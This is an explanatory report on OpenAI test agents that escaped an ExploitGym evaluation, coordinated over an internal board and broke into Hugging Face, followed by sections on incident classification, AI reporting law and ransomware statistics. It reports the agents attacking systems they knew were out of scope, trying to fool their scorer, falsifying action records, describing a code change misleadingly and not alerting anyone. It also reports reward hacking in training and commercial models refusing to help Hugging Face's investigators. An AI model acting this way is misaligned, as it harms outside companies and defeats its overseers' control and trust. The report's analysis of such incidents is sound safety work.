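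The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts at similar exercises. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face user accounts that were already exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return internal data, including credentials for the production systems that serve the company's users. About eleven and a half hours later, an agent ran its own commands on those systems. By then, most of the traffic on the message board was about the attack.

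The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect that an outside process shut them down. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

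### What the agents reached and copied

OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's databases, private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. A criminal with the same access could have tried to sell that access or extort money from Hugging Face.

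The effect on customers seems to have been small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes an assessment that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark called CyberGym. The agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that the software it distributes was clean.

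The main harm to Hugging Face was therefore a loss of confidentiality. The agents also modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it with a misleadingly bland description, but the change never reached a product. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials.

The agents broke into Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the agents had still not discovered a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's statement that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives is therefore true of the break-in but doubtful for the whole project.

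### Who knew what, and when

The table combines the accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of OpenAI's internal software service | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, whose staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Generated so much traffic that the service failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
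| 8–10 July | Reached the internet, took over an outside application and found exposed credentials | OpenAI did not yet know of the attack |
| 11 July | Obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and ran commands there at 16:07 | |
| 12–13 July | Spread through its systems and copied code and data | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unknown AI agents |
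| 17 July | | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced the connection publicly |

The accounts give different starting dates because they start from different events. OpenAI's begins with the agents' access to the internet on 8 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reposts part of Hugging Face's own chronology, which runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The first actions in it took place on an outside computer that the agents later used against Hugging Face. According to the chronology, the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure, which fits an entry at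 04:38 on 11 July, just under 58 hours before the last recorded action.

The accounts also differ on two smaller points. OpenAI dates the first entry on the message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. The earlier entry may have been a test, because the agent that started the board asked for help seven hours after discovering that it could write there. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first enquiry to Hugging Face under 16 July, but OpenAI's report gives 17 July and is the better source for what OpenAI did.

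The reported volume of activity also depends on what each investigator counted. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. Dubach, a blogger, added up the company's daily totals and got 17,613. Wijk and colleagues counted about 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's internal board, most of which Hugging Face could not have seen.

When Hugging Face began to analyse the attack, commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says this let it do in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in its records outside the company. OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents only after it and Hugging Face compared information about credentials.

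### How METR and Redwood counted the agents

Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main board that contained 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments, since the agents had to split each file over hundreds or thousands of entries. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They estimate that the unclassified entries contain a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, which brings the total above 70,000.

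OpenAI also provided about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents wrote and did. It found most of them by searching for agents that had used the board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although many transcripts had gaps.

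The count of 1,200 agents that posted on the board is probably firmer than the count of 700 that took part in an attack, because what counts as taking part is a matter of interpretation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They caught these agents making errors and say there are probably others. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them.

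OpenAI limited the investigation too. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but the public depends mostly on OpenAI for information about the months before.

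### Looking for the scorer

At first, the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass it, and quoted Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report still says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

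Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how they were being scored. Many already knew how to calculate their flags or were confident that their exercises were impossible, so an answer key would have had limited use. Records of other agents' attempts might show what the scorer accepted. The agents' earlier behavior supports this conclusion, since between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack they worked mostly on ways to fool the scorer.

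The investigators also had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89, so it must have found both in at least 86. When asked for each agent's main motive, the AI chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check the classification in detail and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

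Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. This text is worth taking seriously here because the agents wrote openly about cheating and falsifying the record of their actions, with little sign of disguising the reasoning itself. OpenAI also tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so they are less likely to learn to make the text look innocent.

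But the reason an agent writes down may not be what caused it to act. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, and some may have followed the others and written a justification afterwards. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many never explained how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. The published extracts are also short and partly paraphrased, and Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing.

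An experiment would be better evidence of motive than more reading. Researchers could tell some agents that the scorer checks only the flag and see whether they still attack. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment on the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

The agents' written reasoning is clearer evidence of whether they understood their limits. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and the investigators found none that decided the attack was part of the exercise. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

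### Containment, training or the task

Poor containment is the simplest explanation, and strong evidence supports it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Around 26 May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the internal service as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. In late June, staff traced an alert to the same kind of activity but let the test continue. In early July, they learned that agents had taken control of the service. Those in charge of incident response did not understand what the communication between agents meant, and testing resumed two days after OpenAI found the compromise. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents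 entered Hugging Face.

Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in, but the lack of it does not explain why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI attributes the attempt partly to training. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If a scorer rewards a correct result without checking how the model got it, the model can learn to cheat.

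OpenAI found examples of this in its records. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but gained access to the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular timestamp, which the site offered no way to set. The agent took administrator control of its computer and changed the time directly. Both agents received a reward. As one of the research model's training runs progressed, agents probed off-limits systems like this more often, and their improper exchanges of information became more serious.

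These trends support the training explanation but do not prove it. OpenAI looked for them after the attack, knowing what it was looking for, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The trends could also reflect growing skill, since a more capable agent finds more ways around an obstacle. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. OpenAI could test the explanation by retraining a similar model without those rewards and seeing whether it still left the test environment.

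The third explanation is that the agents' assigned task was already hacking. ExploitGym's exercises required them to break into programs, their safeguards had been reduced, and many agents had no legitimate way to finish. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of this difference may be because agents with unsolved exercises kept working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned.

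One of the investigators gives a personal view of the incident in a Planned Obsolescence essay. A reader of the essay similarly suggested that an agent trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is judging it, even if it has no separate wish to attack anyone.

However, agents had also behaved this way on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried but failed to break through the internal software service to reach them. Somebody at Fennick could easily create the same situation by asking an agent to fill in a sales report and forgetting to share one of the files. Irregular has reported an experiment in which agents on ordinary office tasks took offensive actions that nobody had asked for.

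OpenAI's spreadsheet task encouraged the result in one sense, because the agent could not succeed by permitted means and had no evident reward for giving up. But nothing in the task mentioned security or included an instruction to attack, so it is better evidence of a general habit than ExploitGym, where an agent might carry a permitted activity too far.

OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but its own chronology suggests the combination was less rare. Agents first wrote unauthorised files to the internal service in April, asked each other for help in May and used the service to reach the internet later that month. The scale of the attack and the harm to another company were new in July.

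In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the exercise. Even that reduction may not be enough for a test of this size. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, about seven of the 700 would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others used.

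Training and the impossible exercises together explain the agents' behaviour better than either alone. Weak containment explains why that behaviour harmed Hugging Face. The training explanation has the widest consequences, because companies also give persistent agents ordinary work outside tests.

### Other unintended intrusions

Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used an application that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

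| Agents | What they had been asked to do | Access gained | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in training, May | Tasks that depended on files they could not reach | Hugging Face accounts whose credentials were already public | Agents created a repository and relays for their internet traffic through these accounts |
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | ExploitGym exercises | Hugging Face's production systems | Copied code, credentials and data from five customer datasets |
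| OpenAI's research model, July | ExploitGym exercises | Full control inside a customer's application on Modal | Agents used it to attack Hugging Face; Modal says its own platform was not compromised |
| The same two OpenAI models, July | ExploitGym exercises | A user's account at Organization 1 | Agents stored stolen data and attack tools there; OpenAI found no wider damage |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, from April | Cybersecurity tests that had been set up incorrectly | Systems at three organisations | A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems |

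Models from Meta and Google also made unintended intrusions in 2026, during tests run with Irregular, so the problem is wider than one company's training methods. But the cases do not all support the same explanation. OpenAI's agents had to defeat barriers to reach Hugging Face, which shows considerable persistence. If designers accidentally connect a test to the internet, even a less persistent agent could reach a real company, especially if it believes the company is part of the exercise.

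Several of the accounts that OpenAI's agents used belonged to people who had left their credentials exposed. Those people could have stopped the agents from using the credentials by replacing them in time, but Hugging Face's customers had no similar way to stop the agents from taking data from the company's own systems.

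## How these harms are classified

OpenAI's agents copied code, credentials and data from Hugging Face, but California officials decided that the state's AI safety law did not require a report of the break-in. Whether such an event counts depends on why it is being classified. Researchers classify attacks to count them, regulators to decide which ones companies must report, and victims to work out what to fix.

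Researchers who count these harms need a fixed unit. If an agent breaks into Fennick's shop, copies the customer list and encrypts the orders, a researcher can record one attack or two harms, but must count every other intrusion the same way. A reporting rule needs a threshold that a company can apply within days, while it still knows little about what happened. The remedy depends mostly on how the intruder got in, so Fennick's technician has to install the March fix whether the intruder was a person or an agent.

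One set of categories rarely suits all these purposes. For example, OpenAI's High and Critical levels grade what a model can do, so they help the company choose safeguards but don't measure the harm an attack caused.

### Cause, harm, technique and the part AI played

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of well over a thousand risks from published papers and reports. It sorts each risk by cause and by domain. The cause has three parts: the entity responsible (a human, an AI or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The seven domains include "malicious actors and misuse", which covers cyberattacks, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covers AIs pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

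The choice between those two domains often depends on intent, because a directed attack is misuse and an unintended intrusion is a system failure. Fennick's logs could look identical in both cases, so the company might not be able to classify its loss until someone found the operator.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify because OpenAI told the models to hack, as KQED points out, but not to break into another company's servers. MIT treats an outcome as intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal, which leaves open whose goal matters when a human and an AI both act. Many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway, which suggests an intentional act by an AI. But OpenAI did not expect the attack, so it could also be an unintentional act by the people who failed to isolate the test. Both readings are reasonable, so careful researchers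 could classify the event differently.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, classifies events by whether they have caused harm. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. By these definitions, JadePuffer's first attack was an incident, while the failed attempt to install ENCFORGE was probably only a hazard.

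The OECD also runs a monitor that uses AI to label news stories, with mixed results. The software labeled one entry, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, an "incident" on the ground that harm had already occurred, but it based this partly on "actual experiments". The entry also combines attacks on AI agents with attacks by them. Its separate fields for type of harm and severity are a good idea, but the severity field just repeats "AI incident". The OECD warns that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views, and anyone who counts them should read the news stories first.

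MITRE's ATT&CK classifies attacks by the techniques they use. A break-in through Fennick's unpatched shop gets the same code whether a person, a script or an agent carries it out. Except for the AI-enabled techniques that MITRE added in October 2026, the catalogue does not record what kind of attacker acted. Classifying by technique lets defenders look up countermeasures for each one and makes large comparisons easier. In the June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic mapped 13,873 actions to 482 techniques. But a list of techniques is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is, and Anthropic gave each account a separate risk score.

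Sophos sorts attacks by the role AI played. In an AI-generated attack, a model produces something beforehand, such as a phishing email or an exploit, and a person uses it. In an AI-augmented attack, a model helps while the attack is under way. Sophos' example is LameHug, a malicious program from 2025 that used a model hosted on Hugging Face to generate commands suited to each Ukrainian government system it attacked. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps.

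These groups overlap and do not cover every case. Sophos puts automated exploit development under "augmented" and an agent's break-in under "orchestrated", but exploit_agent was built to do both. Sophos also assumes that somebody meant harm, since its two main categories are malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face fit neither category, because no attacker was using them and nobody had tampered with them.

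### California's threshold

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It uses two linked terms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

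- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A "critical safety incident" is an event that the developer must report to the state, normally within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

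- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

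Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four require actual harm, and that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. New York's legislature first passed a definition with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but later adopted California's approach. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

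The damage threshold excludes nearly all ordinary crime. If an agent encrypted the databases of 5,000 firms like Fennick and each spent $200,000 on rebuilding, the total would be exactly $1 billion, but the damage must exceed that amount. A somewhat larger total would count only if the state treated the attacks as a single incident.

The condition about human oversight creates another gap. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps of each attack, sometimes after a couple of minutes' reading. If a similar campaign wrecked $2 billion worth of equipment, the developer could argue that the attack fell outside the cyberattack part of the definition because people had supervised the model. The same damage would count if the operators hadn't checked the model's work. This distinction makes some sense in a law about AI acting alone, but it is a poor way to identify the most harmful attacks.

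### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

Only the fourth kind of incident could cover the break-in, and only if the break-in met every condition. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders knew few of the details. They thought the agents might have used deception, but nobody could yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on specified tasks, not an attack on a real company. They expected the increase in catastrophic risk to be the hardest to establish, since the attack injured nobody and cost little.

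On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. About two weeks later, Wijk and colleagues published evidence that some agents had falsified the records of their actions. These agents were trying to fool a check they believed OpenAI had set up, so the case for deception is now stronger than it was at the hearing.

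Whether catastrophic risk increased is still debatable. The agents caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. Those are two of the three kinds of conduct that the law associates with catastrophe, so a regulator could reasonably treat them as a sign of greater risk. Snow's answer is the official one, but the law's wording does not require it.

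State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its definition of an incident fits the break-in better because it included a model acting autonomously without a user's request. But the action also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so the same argument about risk might have arisen.

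SB 53 has a second reporting route that does not require any harm to have occurred. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state, every three months by default, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company could describe an escaped test agent in this summary, but the company makes the assessment itself and the state receives only the summary. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

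### Proposals for a wider definition

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it may be too narrow. An agent that erased Fennick's orders without reading them would have destroyed their integrity and availability, but might not be covered because it had compromised nothing confidential.

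Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test based on whether the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced skill in cyberattacks or biology, and failures of safety measures would all qualify, even without proof of deception. They argue that companies often cannot establish deception or increased risk without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

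A broad test could bring a state office more reports than it can handle. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena answer that current reports contain little more than a date and a brief summary, so companies could file many more with little effort. This is persuasive about the burden on companies, but the office's staff still have to decide which reports matter. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists how to triage such information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

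Wider reporting would not necessarily give the public more information. The law bars the office from including anything in its reports to the legislature and governor that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to even one death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not depend on intent or human oversight. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

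The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, is a guide to these duties and adds reporting deadlines. Companies have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to property. The code's examples of a cybersecurity breach include cyberattacks and a model's theft of its own weights.

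The code fits the Hugging Face break-in better than the Act does, because the Act's list of harms does not mention stolen code or credentials. OpenAI could also argue that it is exempt, because the Act excludes the testing of models before they reach the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that ran about 95% of the agents. That exemption would cover the stage at which developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

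### Four cases under each scheme

The table applies these definitions to four cases. In the crawler case, the web shop of a small company, Triplegangers, went offline when OpenAI's crawler copied it. Only the Californian answer on Hugging Face comes from a regulator.

| Scheme | JadePuffer | Hugging Face break-in | exploit_agent | Crawler overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, cause | Human or AI, intentional, after deployment | AI, intentional; or human, unintentional. Before deployment for the research model | Human or AI, intentional, after deployment | Human, unintentional; before deployment if the crawler was collecting training data |
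| MIT, domain | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malicious actors and misuse | No clear place |
| OECD | Incident | Incident | Hazard; incident if a generated exploit caused the theft | Incident only if AI "development" includes collecting data |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Exploiting a public-facing application, encrypting data, destroying data | Exploiting a public-facing application, using valid accounts | Exploiting a public-facing application | Resembles denial of service, but with no adversary |
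| Sophos | AI-orchestrated | None | AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act definition | Not reportable; no sign of damage near the threshold | Not reportable, according to California | Not reportable on the known facts | Not reportable |
| EU Act and code | Possibly serious harm to property | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if a generated exploit caused the theft | Probably none |

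Several entries depend on missing facts. For example, the OECD category for exploit_agent would change from hazard to incident if it turns out that its operator used a generated exploit to steal the data that Google found.

The legal answers also depend on somebody being able to identify the model. Nobody has established which model JadePuffer used, so no developer knows it has anything to report. The models that copied themselves in the Palisade worm experiments are probably too small to count as frontier models under SB 53, so a worm built on one of them could do enormous damage without the model's developer having to report it under that law.

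Crawler overload fits this classification worst. Triplegangers' shop became unavailable, but the crawler was not an AI agent and nobody was attacking. The case should be counted among the ways AI companies harm other businesses, but not among AI attacks. The shop's remedy, limiting how fast visitors can request pages, would be the same if the crawler belonged to a search engine.

### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

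Vague categories can produce impressive statistics. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that manage accounts and passwords. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026), all the respondents worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

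The headline describes 84% of the attacks as "linked" to AI, while Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* uses the phrase "weaponized AI in some way". Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) divides the figure into 40% in which the criminals used AI and 44% in which they exploited the victim's own AI agents or systems. More than half of the 84% were therefore attacks on AI, and the attackers may not have used any AI themselves. Sophos had warned against this kind of combined figure.

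The two parts add up to exactly 84%, so Semperis apparently counted no attack in both. That would be surprising, because a criminal who uses AI might well exploit the victim's AI too. If the two kinds of attack had overlapped only by chance, the total would have been about 66%. Perhaps respondents could choose only one answer.

It is also unclear whether the 84% figure counts attacks or victims. Semperis refers to 84% of attacks, while CBS News refers to attacks "experienced by 84% of surveyed victims". The difference could be large, since 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If 100 organisations suffered three attacks each, and 84 of them reported AI in one attack, AI would have played a part in 28% of the attacks.

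The French results raise further doubts. Clubic reports that attackers used AI in 1% of the French cases and exploited the victim's AI in 20%, for a total of 21%. Ransomware gangs work across borders, so it is hard to see why they would use AI in 40% of attacks overall but almost never in France. Respondents in different countries may have understood the question differently or had different evidence. Victims usually cannot tell whether a chatbot helped write the program that encrypted their files.

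Other companies have used narrower definitions. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) lists AI's contributions as more convincing phishing emails, impersonation and credential theft. A victim would need some idea of what the criminal would have written without AI to know that it had improved an email.

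Securin (2026), another security company, applied the strictest test. It analysed 7,061 confirmed victims of 117 ransomware groups in 2025 and found that criminals commonly used AI to draft messages, correct scripts and translate, but that only a small number of campaigns relied on AI in ways critical to carrying them out. Securin gave no percentage for this in its announcement, and its data are a year older than most of the events in the Semperis survey.

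| Definition | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI involved on either side | 84% | Semperis, victims' answers |
| AI made the attack more effective | 65% | Proofpoint, victims' answers |
| Attackers exploited the victim's AI | 44% | Semperis, victims' answers |
| Attackers used AI | 40% | Semperis, victims' answers |
| AI was critical to the campaign | "A small number" | Securin, analysis of known victims |
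| An agent ran the attack from break-in to ransom note | No percentage; JadePuffer is the best documented case | Sysdig, captured programs |

The surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the figures in the rows cannot be subtracted from one another. The rows do show that the 84% figure cannot support a claim about autonomous attacks. Securin, like Semperis and Proofpoint, sells security products, but its more modest finding is less useful for marketing them.

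### Separate attributes instead of one label

Many of these problems would be less serious if investigators recorded the facts separately and let each user combine them. A record could include who or what acted at each stage, what the operator intended, whether the victim lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, what damage occurred and how severe it was. For the Hugging Face incident, the record would show that agents took every step from escape to theft, that OpenAI had ordered an exercise but no attack on another company, and that the main loss was confidentiality. Researchers could then count the incident as a system failure or an intentional act by an AI, and readers could see which they had chosen.

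Chu (2026) similarly argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that sorting attacks on agents by type alone groups together attacks that need different defences. Chu therefore classified 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes to unfold.

The survey also shows the drawbacks. Its grid spreads 144 entries over 28 cells, about five per cell, and Chu does not claim that any cell's count is more accurate than plus or minus one. Chu coded all the entries alone and did not test whether a second person would code them the same way. Coders would probably disagree more about intent and severity than about which part of an agent an attack targets.

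Choosing the list of attributes is difficult. Confidentiality, integrity and availability leave out harm to people. A quarter of Semperis' respondents said employees or their relatives had needed medical or psychological treatment because of ransomware threats, and 23% reported false emergency calls that sent police to someone's location. A record of encrypted files would miss these harms, which matter under laws that count injuries.

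Missing data is the largest drawback of classifying each case by five attributes. If investigators can establish each attribute in 80% of cases, and the gaps are independent, they will have complete records for only 33% of cases (0.8⁵). In practice the gaps are unlikely to be independent, because an investigator without the attacker's logs will probably lack several attributes at once.

The gaps would also bias the totals, because laboratories keep logs of their own agents while criminals hide theirs. If a year had 100 criminal attacks and ten laboratory accidents, and investigators completed the record for 10% of the attacks and 90% of the accidents, they would have ten complete records of attacks and nine of accidents. Anyone who analysed only the complete records would conclude that accidents made up 47% of the total, when the true share was 9%.

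Investigators can reduce this problem by keeping incomplete records, entering "unknown" where they have no evidence, and noting whether each fact was observed, inferred or claimed. JadePuffer's record would then list the origin of the database password as unknown, so journalists would not each have to supply an answer. A single label is still useful on the first day. Sophos designed its categories to give defenders a quick name for an attack in progress, and expects them to use more detailed schemes later. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for the law, in which a company files a simple notice at the start and a fuller report once it has dealt with the emergency.

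## How investigators work out who or what carried out an attack

Investigators need more evidence than AI-written code to record an agent as the attacker. Suppose an attacker breaks into Fennick's shop with a program that a language model wrote. A person may have asked a chatbot for the program and run it himself, or an agent may have written it and decided when to use it. In either case, investigators still wouldn't know who wanted the attack. They therefore have to establish separately who or what wrote the code, who or what chose the actions, and who directed the attack.

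Security companies and journalists often treat evidence about who or what wrote the code as evidence about who or what chose the actions. The mistake is easy to make because code is often all investigators have. An attacker may leave programs on the victim's server, but the conversation that produced them stays with the attacker or the company that runs the model.

### An exploit with an invented severity score

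On 11 May 2026, Google reported that criminals planning a mass attack had a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's makers about the flaw, and they have since fixed it.

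Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was full of explanatory comments like those in teaching materials, and it had detailed help menus and a tidy textbook layout. It also included a severity score that the model had apparently invented, since official scores normally appear when a flaw becomes public and this flaw was still secret. Language models often invent such details, whereas a criminal has little reason to make up a score for his own tool.

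These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the exploit, and the comments would look the same.

Google also cited the type of flaw as evidence that a language model had helped find it. The developer had written an exception into the tool that contradicted its two-factor authentication rule. Automated scanners tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, while language models are good at spotting them. Human reviewers can spot them too, so the flaw is stronger evidence against a scanner than against a person. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it presumably had no record of the conversation that could settle the matter.

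The script also contains no evidence that an agent would have run the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) called this the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. "Confirmed" is too strong for a judgement that rests largely on style, and Google itself claimed high confidence rather than proof. It is unclear why the attack did not happen. Google says its discovery may have prevented it, while SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with it.

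Code can sometimes contain evidence of what a person asked a model to write, as well as of who or what wrote it. Google describes CANFAIL, a malicious program used against Ukrainian organisations, in which comments identify whole blocks of code as unused. Google infers that the operator asked a model for filler to hide the harmful parts.

PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, provides better evidence that a model chose the actions. It sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, then taps or swipes where the model's output specifies. Investigators can see this in the code without judging its style. However, the operator supplies the goal separately, so the code does not reveal everything the operator wanted.

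### How much each sign is worth

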